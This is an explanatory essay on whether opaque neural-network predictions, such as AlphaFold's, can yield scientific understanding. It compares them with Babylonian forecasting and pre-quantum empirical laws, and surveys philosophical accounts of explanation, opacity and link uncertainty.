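# Can opaque AI predictions lead to scientific understanding? The comparison with the unexplained findings behind quantum physics

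## Prediction, explanation and understanding

Neural networks are computer programs that learn from examples to make predictions. Scientists use them to forecast the weather, predict the shapes of proteins and search for new materials, and in some of these fields the networks outperform calculations that start from physical theory. Their developers can examine every number in a network and still be unable to explain how it arrives at its answers. Physicists, computer scientists and philosophers disagree about whether such predictions can lead to scientific understanding.

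One answer is that explanation tends to come later. Physicists around 1900 had measurements that they could not derive from any theory, and quantum mechanics grew out of the effort to account for them. The unexplained successes of neural networks might lead to new science in the same way. Kepler's laws fitted the positions of the planets decades before Newton derived them from gravitation. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) groups these laws with Planck's early formula for the radiation of hot bodies, as equations that fitted the data with no principle behind them. *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy* (Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao, 2026) compares opaque models with computer simulations. Twenty years ago some astronomers dismissed colleagues who relied heavily on simulations as not doing real theory. The field now accepts simulations as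 part of its knowledge, and it may come to accept opaque models too.

The opposing view is that prediction without theory is not insight, however accurate, and that a theory may never follow. Shalyt and colleagues themselves lean this way. They describe AI as going through the history of physics backwards, because early programs such as BACON searched data for explicit equations, while celebrated recent systems, such as the protein predictor AlphaFold and the weather model GraphCast, predict very well but offer no clear theory. *Is machine learning good or bad for the natural sciences?* (2024) says more bluntly that AlphaFold succeeded at a task where performance matters more than understanding, whereas natural scientists care, in the long run, almost exclusively about understanding. Even King, who expects machines to automate discovery, argues in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026)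 that a predictor alone does not do science, because people supply its problem, data and measure of success.

### How a network learns to predict

An artificial neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the sum, such as one that turns every negative number into zero. Engineers arrange neurons in layers, with the outputs of one layer becoming the inputs of the next. The first layer might receive the pixels of a photograph or the sequence of amino acids in a protein, and the last might output a label for the photograph or the shape of the protein. Boge, in *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*, writes the whole network as a single function, M<sub>θ</sub>: X → Y, where X is the space of data, Y is the space of answers, and θ stands for all the adjustable weights.

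The weights usually start at random values, and a training program, rather than a person, corrects them step by step. A toy network might have a single weight, w, and only multiply its input by w. Suppose the right answer for the input 2 is 6, and w starts at 1, so the network answers 2. The program measures the error as the square of the gap, (2w − 6)², and computes how steeply the error changes with w. That slope is 4(2w − 6), here −16, and the minus sign means that the error will shrink if w grows. The program therefore subtracts a tenth of the slope from w, which raises w to 2.6 and the answer to 5.2. The next step raises w to 2.92 and the answer to 5.84, and further steps bring w closer to 3.

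A real network goes through the same routine with a great many examples and weights. The largest networks have trillions of weights (Buijsman and Durán, 2024, *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*), too many for anyone to follow as they change or to inspect afterwards for the patterns the network relies on. Training adjusts the weights to lower the error, whether or not the changes match causes in the world. Engineers then test the network on examples kept out of training, and a low error on those is the usual evidence that it predicts well.

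### A pattern in nature or a pattern in networks

An unexplained regularity is a stable pattern that people can state or predict but cannot derive from any accepted theory. In discussions of AI, the term refers to two different things.

The unexplained finding can be a pattern in nature that a network uses to make predictions. AlphaFold predicts a protein's folded shape from its amino-acid sequence, so there must be some regularity linking the two. That regularity is encoded in the network's weights, but nobody has written it down. An explanation of it would belong to biology and chemistry.

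It can also mean a pattern in how networks themselves behave. For example, researchers have found that a network's error falls along a smooth curve as they increase its size, its training data or the amount of computation used to train it. They call the formula for such a curve a scaling law. The formula fits on one line, but its derivation is missing. An explanation would be part of a theory of learning machines, and even a complete one might not improve our understanding of protein folding.

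Buijsman and Durán take a related distinction from the philosopher Srećković and colleagues. For a single forecast, a process explanation accounts for how the model reached its output, while a phenomenon explanation accounts for the thing in the world that the forecast is about. If a network labels a scan malignant because of a bright patch near one edge, the patch explains the label but may have nothing to do with why the tumour grew.

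### Hempel and Oppenheim's thesis

A prediction is a statement of what someone will observe in a case not yet seen, whatever method produced it. An explanation is an account of why something happens that lets people tell what would change if conditions changed. Understanding is the ability to see what follows from an explanation and to use it to answer new questions.

The online essay *Gears vs Behavior* gives an example of accurate prediction without explanation. Hundreds of teams compete to predict how a wheel will turn when someone turns a crank connected to it through a closed gearbox. The best entry combines several machine-learning models and is extremely accurate, but it does not represent the gears. It gives an engineer no idea what to expect inside the box, because boxes with different insides can turn the wheel in exactly the same way. If a tooth on one gear broke, those boxes might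 start to behave differently, but the model would still predict the old motion.

The most influential account of explanation in twentieth-century philosophy of science left little room for such a gap. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, begin with a thermometer that someone plunges into hot water. The mercury drops for a moment and then climbs. It drops because the heat reaches the glass first and the tube widens; it climbs because the mercury then warms as well and expands much more than glass does. Some sentences in this account describe the circumstances, and Hempel and Oppenheim label them C<sub>1</sub>, …, C<sub>k</sub>. Others state general laws, L<sub>1</sub>, …, L<sub>r</sub>, here laws about expansion and the conduction of heat. Together the two groups form the *explanans*, the part that explains. The sentence E that describes the mercury's motion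 is the *explanandum*. A sound explanation has to meet four conditions:

- E follows logically from the explanans.
- The explanans contains general laws, and the derivation needs them.
- Experiment or observation could, at least in principle, test the explanans.
- The sentences of the explanans are true.

None of these conditions depends on when someone derives E. The derivation is an explanation if people already know E and supply the circumstances and laws afterwards, and a prediction if they derive E before the event. Hempel and Oppenheim conclude that explanation and prediction have the same logical form and differ only in what people know and when they know it. They therefore hold that "the car overturned because a tyre blew out at speed" is not yet a full explanation, because nobody could have predicted the accident from that information alone.

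Critics attacked both claims in the thesis. The philosopher Michael Scriven used paresis, a late stage of syphilis, to argue against the claim that every full explanation could have served as a prediction. Only people with untreated syphilis get paresis, so the syphilis seems to explain it. But most people with untreated syphilis never get paresis, so a doctor who predicted it for a given patient would usually be wrong. Hempel could answer, as with the tyre, that the explanation is incomplete. The converse claim, that a derivation which predicts an event also explains it, matters more for neural networks and has held up less well against criticism.

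A sharp fall of the barometer predicts a storm but does not explain it, because low air pressure causes both. Suppose, for illustration, that the pressure is low on 20% of days, that a storm follows 60% of those days and 5% of the rest, and that the barometer is always accurate. When the barometer reads low, the probability of a storm is 0.6. If someone pushes the needle down by hand, the probability is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.16, the same as on any day, because moving the needle does not change the air pressure.

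The flagpole example avoids a reply that a defender of Hempel and Oppenheim can make to the barometer example, that the rule about barometers is not a law of nature because it fails whenever the instrument breaks. The flagpole example relies on a genuine law, that light travels in straight paths. A pole of height *h* under a sun at elevation α throws a shadow of length *s* = *h*/tan α, so a ten-metre pole has a ten-metre shadow when the sun stands at 45 degrees. The same law yields *h* = *s* tan α, so one can also calculate the pole's height from the shadow. Both derivations meet all four conditions, but only the first explains anything, because the pole causes the shadow by blocking the light and the shadow has no effect on the pole. The logical form of the derivations does not capture this direction of dependence.

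In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2018) gives this missing element a notation. He writes P(y|x) for the probability of y given that one *sees* x, and P(y|do(x)) for its probability given that one *brings about* x. In the barometer example these are 0.6 and 0.16. Pearl's main point is that passive observations alone, however many, cannot determine the second quantity; one also needs an experiment or assumptions about what causes what. A third level covers questions about what would have happened had things gone differently, such as whether the aspirin stopped a headache. Pearl also wrote that no learning machine operating at the time could answer questions about interventions it had not met before. That remark is dated now that AI systems plan and run experiments, but the limit on what can be learned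 from passive records still holds.

A network's forecast probably does not have the form Hempel and Oppenheim describe. The output follows strictly from the input and the weights, but no law of nature is among the premises. One could propose the whole network as a single law, "every protein with sequence x has the shape M<sub>θ</sub>(x)", but testing would show it to be false, because real networks make some errors. It would then fail the fourth condition, that the premises be true. So the thesis would not turn a network's forecasts into explanations even without the flagpole objection.

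### Toulmin's Babylonians and Ionians

In *Foresight and Understanding* (1961), the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin separated prediction from explanation by comparing the astronomers of Babylon with the philosophers of Ionia, the Greek coast of what is now Turkey. The Babylonians recorded the sky for centuries and found cycles in their records, such as the repetition of eclipses after 223 lunar months, or a little over eighteen years. They made good forecasts by doing arithmetic on these cycles. The Ionians forecast almost nothing, but they proposed explanations. Anaximander taught that the sun and moon were wheels of fire wrapped in mist, each visible through a hole, and that an eclipse happened when the hole closed. His idea was wrong and couldn't be used to predict eclipses, but it was an attempt to explain what an eclipse is. Toulmin concluded that the Babylonians had foresight without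 understanding, and that science must therefore aim at more than forecasting.

Pearl applies the comparison to machine learning, with the Babylonians as masters of black-box prediction. He credits the Greek habit of imagining models with leading Eratosthenes to measure the Earth. Eratosthenes knew that the midsummer sun stood overhead at Syene, in southern Egypt, but about a fiftieth of a circle from the vertical at Alexandria, and he inferred that the Earth's circumference was fifty times the distance between the towns. A table of shadow lengths contains the same numbers, but only someone who pictures a round Earth under distant sunlight has a reason to multiply by fifty.

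The history is more complicated than Toulmin's contrast suggests. Steele (2025) reports in *The place of theory in Babylonian astral science* that specialists all regard Babylonian astronomy as science. Much of the dispute with those who disagree is about whether the Babylonians had theories or merely fitted numbers to observations. *Astronomy and culture in Late Babylonian Uruk* describes both empirical methods for predicting events and mathematical theories of how the sun, the moon and five planets move. A scheme for a planet's changing speed does more than repeat old records, but it doesn't explain what moves the planet. That limitation is enough for Toulmin's purpose, though his account of the Babylonians is better read as an idealized example than as accurate history.

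### What it takes to understand

If predicting well is not understanding, we need an account of what understanding is. The accounts below all tie understanding to explanation until Lipton's, which does not.

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), James Woodward argues that an explanation answers what-if questions about how the outcome would have differed if someone had changed one factor and left the rest alone. One of his examples is a block sliding down a slope. Its acceleration is *a* = *g* sin φ − μ*g* cos φ, where φ is the angle of the slope, μ measures the friction and *g* is the acceleration of free fall. The formula explains the block's acceleration because it shows how a steeper slope or a smoother surface would change it. A relation that holds under some interventions but not others still explains within that range, so on Woodward's account explanations can be shallow or deep.

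Henk de Regt's account of understanding focuses on the person who uses the theory. In a 2017 book, he proposes that a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without performing exact calculations. For example, anyone who pictures a gas as a crowd of flying molecules can see, without writing down an equation, that heating it in a closed vessel makes the molecules hit the walls harder and more often, so the pressure must rise. Whether a theory meets this criterion depends on the scientists' skills and habits. In *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, de Regt and Dieks (2003) accept that the standard therefore changes over time. To understand a phenomenon, scientists also need an explanation of it, which they build using an intelligible theory.

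Michael Strevens thinks that this requires too much skill. In *No Understanding without Explanation*, Strevens (2013) defends what he calls the simple view, that a person understands why something happens if and only if they grasp a correct explanation of it. Grasping an explanation takes more than knowing that it is correct. A student who knows on good authority that Newton's laws entail Kepler's, but has no idea how the derivation goes, does not understand Kepler's laws. The explanation must also be correct. Creationists who believe that a great flood cut the Grand Canyon within about a year may follow their own story perfectly, but they do not understand how the canyon formed. Strevens treats the ability de Regt cares about separately, as understanding *with* a theory, which is the capacity to use the theory to explain things. A person can have this capacity even when the theory is false,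 as historians of chemistry do with phlogiston.

In his 2009 essay "Understanding without Explanation", Peter Lipton argued that people can understand something without having an explanation of it. He identified understanding with the benefits that explanations bring, such as knowledge of causes and of what had to happen, and argued that people sometimes get those benefits in other ways. Someone who plays with an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, may come to understand why planets sometimes appear to move backwards in the sky without being able to put it into words. Lipton held that something a person cannot put into words is not an explanation. Strevens replies that a person can grasp an explanation without being able to state it, which seems right. Lipton's other main example, Galileo's argument that heavy bodies cannot fall faster than light ones, is harder to answer. Galileo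 imagined a heavy body tied to a light one. If heavy bodies fell faster, the light body should hold the heavy one back, yet the pair should fall faster than the heavy body alone because it weighs more. The contradiction shows that weight makes no difference to how fast bodies fall, but it does not reveal the physics responsible. Strevens answers that either the intuitions behind the argument form part of the correct explanation, in which case the listener has grasped some of it, or they do not, and the listener only has an impression of understanding. This answer is consistent, but it saves the simple view by crediting the listener with grasping a fragment of the explanation that the listener could not identify.

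Some philosophers accept a weaker kind of understanding, in which a person understands a subject as a whole without having to explain any particular fact in it. Boge grants that people might gain this directly from a network's predictions, but expects it to fall well short of the understanding that a suitable explanation gives.

### A tide table

A harbour master has fifty years of records of the time and height of every high tide at one quay. She knows nothing about gravity, but she compiles a tide table for next year from these records alone. High tides come about every 12 hours and 25 minutes, and especially high ones roughly every fifteen days. Captains plan by the table and seldom run aground.

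If high water at a quay came at 3.10 this morning, and each high water there follows the last by about 12 hours and 25 minutes, the next will come at about 3.35 this afternoon. If that rule counts as a law, Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions imply that the morning tide explains the afternoon tide. But neither tide causes the other, just as the barometer doesn't cause the storm. Both tides come from the pull of the moon and sun on a turning Earth. Hempel and Oppenheim could deny that a rule about one quay is a law. The difference between predicting and explaining would then depend mostly on what makes something a law, and little on the logical form they share.

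Suppose she adds a column for the moon and notices that the highest tides come shortly after new and full moon. The table now suggests a cause. It can also be used to infer in both directions, as with the flagpole and its shadow. If clouds hid the moon for a month, a captain could estimate its phase from the height of the water.

Woodward's test shows what she lacks. A captain can use the table to see what to expect on Thursday instead of Wednesday, but switching days changes only the captain's plans. The table cannot be used to work out what the tides would be like if the moon were half as far away. Newton's theory can, because the force that raises tides varies with the inverse cube of the distance and so would be about eight times as strong. Gravity alone is not enough to predict what would happen if the port dredged its channel, but an engineer who also takes into account the shape of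 the seabed can work it out. The table contains only records of the old channel, so it may be wrong once the dredging is done, and nothing in it would reveal the error.

The harbour master's table does not meet de Regt's criterion because it contains no theory for her to use. A physicist can see without calculation that tides must be largest when the sun and moon pull along the same line. The harbour master may look at a half moon and say just as quickly that this week's high waters will be modest. An onlooker in her own harbour could not tell the difference, but she relies on remembered patterns, while the physicist uses a theory that also covers harbours neither of them has seen.

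For Strevens, the table contains no explanation to grasp. He also uses the tides to argue against de Regt that people can understand them by following the explanation from gravity, even if they could never have put it together. The simple view also requires the explanation to be correct, and Galileo's was not. He attributed the tides to the seas sloshing about as the Earth spins and circles the sun, and he denied that the moon influenced them. His mechanism naturally gives one high tide a day, but most coasts have two. The harbour master would have predicted the tides better than Galileo, but on the simple view neither of them understood the tides.

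Lipton would be the most willing to credit her with understanding. If the moon column in the records leads her to believe that the tides depend on the moon, she has some causal knowledge, though she cannot say how the moon affects them. The records give her good reason to investigate that dependence, but they do not establish it, because they would look the same if a third factor drove both the moon's motion and the tides.

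She can trace every entry in the tide table back to the records and redo the arithmetic by hand, but the table still does not explain the tides. A neural network trained on the same records would add a second difficulty, because she could no longer follow how the records led to the forecast. Removing that difficulty would leave her where she was with the table, able to trace the forecast but without an explanation of the tides.

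## What is opaque in a neural network, and what that rules out

A model is opaque when people cannot understand how it gets from input to output, even if they can see every number in it. If a harbour master replaced her tide table with a neural network, she could print out all its weights and, with enough time, redo any forecast on paper. But she could not tell from the printout why the network forecasts an unusually high tide on Thursday.

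Part of the difficulty appears even in a network with two weights, *a* and *b*, which multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b*. If the right answer for the input 1 is 6, any two weights whose product is 6 will work. If *a* starts at 1 and *b* at 2, and the training program subtracts a twentieth of the slope at each step, the weights settle near 2.2 and 2.7. Swapping the starting values swaps the final ones. The two networks give the same answer to every input, so we can't learn anything about the problem from the value of *a* alone. We can see what this network does by multiplying its weights together, but nobody has a comparable shortcut for millions of weights arranged in layers.

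### Kinds of opacity

Paul Humphreys, in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), calls a process epistemically opaque to a person who does not know all the steps that matter to its result. The opacity is essential if the person could not know them all, given the limits of human minds. A weather simulation takes far more steps than anyone could check, so it is opaque in this sense, and so is a neural network that forecasts the weather. Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (2025), points out that the simulation's programmers know what physics its output depends on, because they built in the Navier–Stokes equations, the laws of fluid motion, but nobody can describe an ordinary network's calculation in such terms.

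Kathleen Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020) distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about a program. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm that the whole system carries out. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code realises that algorithm, and run transparency is knowledge of what happened when a particular machine ran the program on particular data. An engineer can read a network's code and record every number it computes during a run, and still lack functional transparency.

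In *Two Dimensions of Opacity and the Deep Learning Predicament*, Florian Boge (2022) distinguishes how a network changes in response to data from what it has learned. Suppose engineers train a network to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of dogs, and most of the wolves happen to be standing in snow. The network may come to rely on the snow, and the engineers could fully understand the training procedure without knowing this. For scientists who want to use a network to learn about the world, the opacity of what it has learned is the more serious problem.

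Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025) warn in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* that even when people discover which features of the world a model tracks, those features may look like an arbitrary mix that matches no existing scientific concept. They also note that a complicated network sometimes learns a simple representation, so having many weights does not rule one out.

### Why training is hard to follow

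*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) argues that training itself is opaque, even though engineers write the program, choose the data and can record every change to every weight, because it behaves like the complex systems that natural scientists study, such as the weather. The paper identifies three properties responsible for this.

Stein and Raidl illustrate sensitivity to the starting point with a formula from population biology, *x*<sub>n+1</sub> = 4*x*<sub>n</sub>(1 − *x*<sub>n</sub>). Ten rounds of the formula lead to about 0.530 when the starting value is 0.51, but to about 0.996 when it is 0.52. In neural networks, the recipe for drawing the random starting weights seems to matter more than their exact values. In one experiment they cite, a network trained successfully with one recipe and failed to train at all with another that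 differed in a single parameter. Engineers often have to find a good recipe by trial and error.

Training also involves feedback between weights. In the two-weight network, the slope for *a* is 2*b*(*ab* − 6), so the correction to *a* depends on the current value of *b*, and the new value of *a* then affects the next correction to *b*. In a large network, every correction may depend on all the other weights. Stein and Raidl suggest that this may be why researchers struggle to derive a usable theory of how the weights of realistic networks change. Researchers instead train networks repeatedly and generalise from the results, which carries the usual risks of statistical inference, including findings that other teams cannot reproduce.

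Training is also sensitive to the data, including the order of the examples. In an experiment by Koh and Liang, changing one training image too slightly for anyone to see reversed a network's answers on 16 of 30 test images.

Stein and Raidl conclude that some opacity may be irreducible, because removing the properties that cause it would change how networks learn. They have good evidence that training is hard to anticipate, but the claim of irreducibility is more speculative. They themselves suggest looking for coarser descriptions. Ecologists can write equations for the numbers of predators and prey without following each animal, and a similar approach may work for weights. A network's training history may also matter less than the finished network. Similarly, physiologists worked out how the heart pumps blood without retracing its evolution.

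### Sullivan's argument

It is tempting to conclude that if nobody understands a model, nobody can use it to understand anything else. The philosopher Emily Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, rejects this inference. Her argument has four premises:

1. People can use a model to understand something without knowing how the model carries out its steps.
2. Opacity rules out understanding only when it is complete, so that people know nothing about the model except its inputs and outputs.
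3. Neural networks are not completely opaque.
4. Equally opaque networks provide different amounts of understanding, depending on how much evidence connects them to the world.

She concludes that the main obstacle to understanding is link uncertainty, a lack of scientific evidence for the link between a model and the thing it is about.

She supports the opening premise with the example of a program that calculates factorials, such as 4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24. The program might keep a running product, or it might first break 4! into 4 × 3!, then 3! into 3 × 2!, and multiply only at the end. A scientist can use a climate model that relies on factorials to explain a climate pattern without knowing which method the computer uses.

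Her other example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregated neighbourhoods. Coins of two kinds sit on a checkerboard, and a coin moves to an empty square if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind. After enough moves the board is segregated. Nobody needs to follow the individual coins to see that fairly mild preferences could segregate a city. Finding out whether they did so in real cities took evidence about why people move house, which researchers gathered only years later. Until then, the model was what Sullivan calls a *how-possibly* explanation, an account of how something could happen. Link uncertainty kept it from being a *how-actually* explanation.

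Sullivan grants that Schelling's model would explain nothing if people knew only that mixed coins went in and clustered coins came out. But engineers know more about a neural network than its inputs and outputs. They choose its architecture, know how training adjusts it, and can check roughly which parts of an image affect its answer.

For the last premise, she compares three networks that she takes to be equally opaque. One of them, Deep Patient, used medical records to predict which of 78 conditions a patient would develop. Its developers trained it on the records of about 700,000 people. It did better than competing models but had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy to predict. The developers suspected this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so how often a patient is tested does little to predict who will get it. That suggests the model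 partly tracks doctors' decisions instead of disease.

A network that recognises melanoma from photographs of moles has much lower link uncertainty, because dermatologists already have extensive evidence connecting a mole's appearance with cancer. A network that predicted sexual orientation from dating-website photographs is at the other extreme. Given five photographs each of a gay man and a straight man, it correctly identified which was which 91% of the time, and 83% of the time for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory that prenatal hormones influence both orientation and the shape of the face. But the network's predictions also relied on grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with prenatal hormones. Sullivan concludes that the network gives no understanding of why orientations differ, and that this failure is not due to its opacity.

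### Where critics disagree

The philosophers Beisbart and Räz objected that Sullivan's examples don't provide how-actually explanations, which people usually want when they ask why something happens. Deep Patient shows that one can predict schizophrenia from medical records, but this suggests little about how schizophrenia develops.

The comparison with factorials also has a weakness. Calling the weights a mere implementation assumes that people already know what the weights compute. People do know what a factorial is before they ask a computer to calculate one, so only the method is hidden from them. With a neural network, they do not know the rule either. Even black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels allow 2<sup>784</sup>, or roughly 10<sup>236</sup>, possible inputs, and nobody can write down a short rule that picks out the ones showing a handwritten 7.

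Comparing the three networks shows that evidence about the link matters, but it doesn't establish as much as Sullivan needs. The networks are all equally opaque, so the comparison cannot show how much people would gain if one of them became less opaque.

The two critics also argued that link uncertainty and opacity are hard to separate. Sullivan's own paper, *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, discusses an example that shows why. Medical researchers built a network to estimate the risk that patients with pneumonia would die, and it classified patients with asthma as low-risk. Hospitals were already giving those patients special treatment, so they tended to survive. The network had found a real pattern in the records, but a doctor who relied on it to decide whom to treat could have done serious harm. Discovering the mistake requires finding out what the network does with asthma,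 which is knowledge about the model as well as about its link to the world.

In the same chapter, a reply to the philosophers Michael Tamir and Elay Shech, Sullivan makes several points that bear on these objections. She writes that people must know what task a model performs, but that how it performs the task is a matter of implementation. Which details they need to know depends on what they are trying to understand. She accepts that it may help to know which features a network relies on, because that can reduce link uncertainty. She also holds that a model need not itself be an explanation, since it can suggest one that researchers then support with evidence from elsewhere. This is a considerable concession, because if people sometimes have to find out what a network relies on before they can establish the link, then opacity is sometimes an obstacle to understanding, even if Sullivan prefers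 to describe the problem as missing evidence.

Beisbart's 2025 paper takes the disagreement further by writing out a network's forecast as an argument. As under Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions, the obstacle to counting the forecast as an explanation is that the rule the network uses to predict tomorrow's weather from today's is not a known law. That rule might break down into premises that state laws, causes or mechanisms, in which case the network would contain an explanation, but scientists who have only trained and run the network cannot tell whether it does. To understand why the forecast came true, they would have to know the explanation, have good reason to accept it and be able to reason with it.

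Beisbart argues that reducing link uncertainty would not necessarily help. Scientists could have overwhelming evidence that a network correctly tracks correlations in the weather and still not know whether it contains an explanation. Similarly, a barometer can predict storms without explaining them. Sullivan could reply that she means a link between a model and real causes, which predictive success alone does not establish. This reading makes her claim much more plausible, but it leaves open how anyone could check the link without first finding out which causes, if any, the network represents.

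Beisbart describes one way to learn about causes without looking inside the model. Knüsel and Baumberger trained a machine-learning model on records of the Earth's temperature and the influences on it. The model reproduced the observed warming when they included the human influences, but not when they left them out. This supports the conclusion that human activity caused at least part of the warming. The method works only if the model has the connections right and no other cause changes along with the one the researchers vary, so they must already know a fair amount about the climate. They need to know very little about the model's inner workings, which supports Sullivan's view. Scientists can't get an explanation from a single forecast by an opaque model, but they can experiment on the model and use the results to help build an explanation.

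### What AlphaFold predicts

AlphaFold is a good test for this dispute because its predictions are unusually accurate and biologists use them constantly. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein can do. The 2021 version, AlphaFold 2, takes in the protein's amino acid sequence and the sequences of related proteins from other organisms. The related sequences help show which parts of the chain touch in the folded protein. If two positions far apart on the chain tend to change together as the protein evolves, they probably touch, because a change in one has to fit the other. AlphaFold 2 outputs coordinates for the protein's atoms and a confidence score for each part of the structure.

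Finding a protein's shape by experiment, for instance by scattering X-rays off a crystal of it, is slow and expensive. By 2020 biologists had put about 170,000 structures into the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, and AlphaFold's developers trained it on structures from there. That year they entered it in CASP, a contest in which teams predict structures that experimenters have found but not yet published. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021) reports a median error of 0.96 ångströms in the position of the protein's backbone, against 2.8 for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms across. The developers have since released predictions for over 200 million proteins.

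Some of those predictions are wrong even where the program's confidence is high. Terwilliger and colleagues compared predictions with experimental data and found that many matched very closely, while others had distorted shapes or parts facing the wrong way. Their title calls the predictions "valuable hypotheses" that do not replace experiments.

Boge notes in *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge* that two Nobel Prizes in 2024 went to researchers who had contributed to AI or made discoveries with its help. One was the chemistry prize, which John Jumper and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind shared for AlphaFold. The Nobel committee credited them with solving the 50-year-old problem of predicting protein structures. Biologists also use "the protein-folding problem" to refer to two other questions: how the forces between atoms make a given sequence take one shape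 and not another, and how a protein finds that shape so quickly.

The speed is puzzling because a chain of amino acids can fold into so many shapes. Suppose each of 100 amino acids could take only three positions. The chain would then have 3<sup>100</sup>, or about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup>, possible shapes. If it tried ten trillion every second, it would need more than 10<sup>27</sup> years to try them all. Many proteins fold in less than a second, so they must follow a much more direct route.

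AlphaFold outputs the end of that route, but not the route itself. In *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding*, Carlos Outeiral and colleagues (2022) compared the sequences of shapes that several such programs generate with laboratory evidence about how proteins fold, to see whether the programs' intermediate steps resemble real folding. The programs captured a little information about the folding pathway, but less than trivial features such as chain length provide.

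AlphaFold also can't be used to answer some basic what-if questions. Most proteins unfold when they get hot enough, and many unfold in strong acid. An explanation of folding should help a biochemist work out when this will happen. AlphaFold 2 has no input for temperature or acidity, so biochemists can't use it to predict the effect of changing either.

### Has AlphaFold learned any physics?

AlphaFold does not explain folding, but it might contain part of an explanation. A protein usually settles into the shape with the lowest free energy, roughly as a ball settles at the bottom of a bowl. If AlphaFold has learned a rule for scoring shapes by their energy, it has learned some of the relevant physics.

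James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov (2022) tested this idea in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*. They suspected that AlphaFold 2 uses the related sequences to find roughly the right shape and then improves it with something like an energy function. So they withheld the related sequences and supplied candidate shapes instead, some close to the true structure and some far from it. AlphaFold's outputs and confidence scores indicated which candidates were close more accurately than programs designed for the purpose, so it behaved as if it had an approximate energy function.

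This is good evidence that AlphaFold 2 does more than copy patterns from related sequences, but it does not show that the program represents forces between atoms. A rule that scored shapes by their resemblance to parts of known proteins might rank many candidates in the same order, because known proteins have low-energy shapes.

Tests with altered proteins can help to separate these possibilities. AlphaFold 3 (2024) also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, including small ones called ligands. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics of protein-ligand interactions*, Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill (2025) gave AlphaFold 3 and three similar programs cases in which binding no longer made physical sense. In one case, they took an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy, and replaced the amino acids around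 the binding pocket with glycine, the smallest amino acid. This removed most of the contacts that hold ATP in place, but the programs still placed ATP much as before. When the researchers instead filled the pocket with a bulky amino acid, the programs still strongly favoured the original site, and some of their predictions had overlapping atoms.

A program that calculated the forces involved should have reacted more strongly to these changes. More likely, the programs had been trained on many similar enzymes with ATP in that pocket and reproduced the pattern. The test is somewhat harsh, because the programs have to place the ligand somewhere and can indicate uncertainty only through a low confidence score. The result also does not contradict Roney and Ovchinnikov, who tested a different version of AlphaFold on a different task. AlphaFold may have learned a scoring rule that agrees with physics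 on proteins like those in nature but fails on proteins that evolution would never produce.

In both experiments, the researchers treated the program as a black box and varied its inputs, as Sullivan would recommend. The experiments also support her critics, because the researchers needed to learn something about the model.

### A trilemma about AlphaFold

Even if nobody can explain AlphaFold's predictions, one can ask whether they count as scientific knowledge. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* sets out three claims that each look reasonable but cannot all be true:

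- AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
- A prediction that nobody has confirmed is not scientific knowledge unless it follows from theories, laws or mechanisms that are themselves scientific knowledge.
- Scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque, meaning that no human being knows it or has any way of getting at it.

AlphaFold can predict the shape of a protein that nobody has examined in a laboratory. If that prediction is scientific knowledge, it must follow from some principle of folding that is also scientific knowledge. No human knows such a principle. If it exists, it is inside AlphaFold, where nobody can access it, so science would contain something strongly opaque.

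One could deny that AlphaFold produces knowledge, but then much current research would rest on something less than knowledge, since drug researchers often use structures from the database without testing them first. Terwilliger and colleagues call the predictions hypotheses. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* dismisses this as a change of label, arguing that scientists treat predicted and experimental structures the same way. But if some confident predictions are badly wrong, scientists may have good reason to treat the two differently.

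Another option is to drop the requirement for a known principle, but a good record of predictions doesn't seem to be enough for scientific knowledge. Astronomers know that Halley's comet will return in 2061 because they can derive its return from a theory. The paper contrasts them with a guru who has a good record of predicting which future discoveries will deserve a Nobel Prize. If that record were enough, the guru's next prediction would already be a discovery, which seems absurd.

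The paper gives up the claim that scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque. It relies on the philosopher Alexander Bird, who holds that science as a whole can know something that no individual scientist knows. On Bird's account, knowledge must be possible to state as a proposition, come from a process that tends to filter out errors, and be available for use in further research or decisions. The paper argues that AlphaFold's hidden principle meets these conditions because scientists check the program's output and build on it. Bird had in mind things like a library book, which people could read even if nobody currently remembers its contents. Extending his account to a principle that nobody can read is a much bigger step. The paper admits that if a black box fell out of the sky, it would be absurd to immediately treat its inaccessible contents as scientific knowledge. AlphaFold differs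 because scientists built it from their own data and continue to test its predictions.

The weakest part of this solution is its assumption that AlphaFold contains a principle of folding at all. The paper leaves to a separate investigation whether the program relies on shortcuts that have little to do with how proteins fold. The tests with altered binding pockets suggest that at least AlphaFold 3 sometimes does. If AlphaFold's success comes from a collection of such shortcuts, there is no hidden principle to know, and accepting that knowledge can be opaque would not turn the predictions into knowledge.

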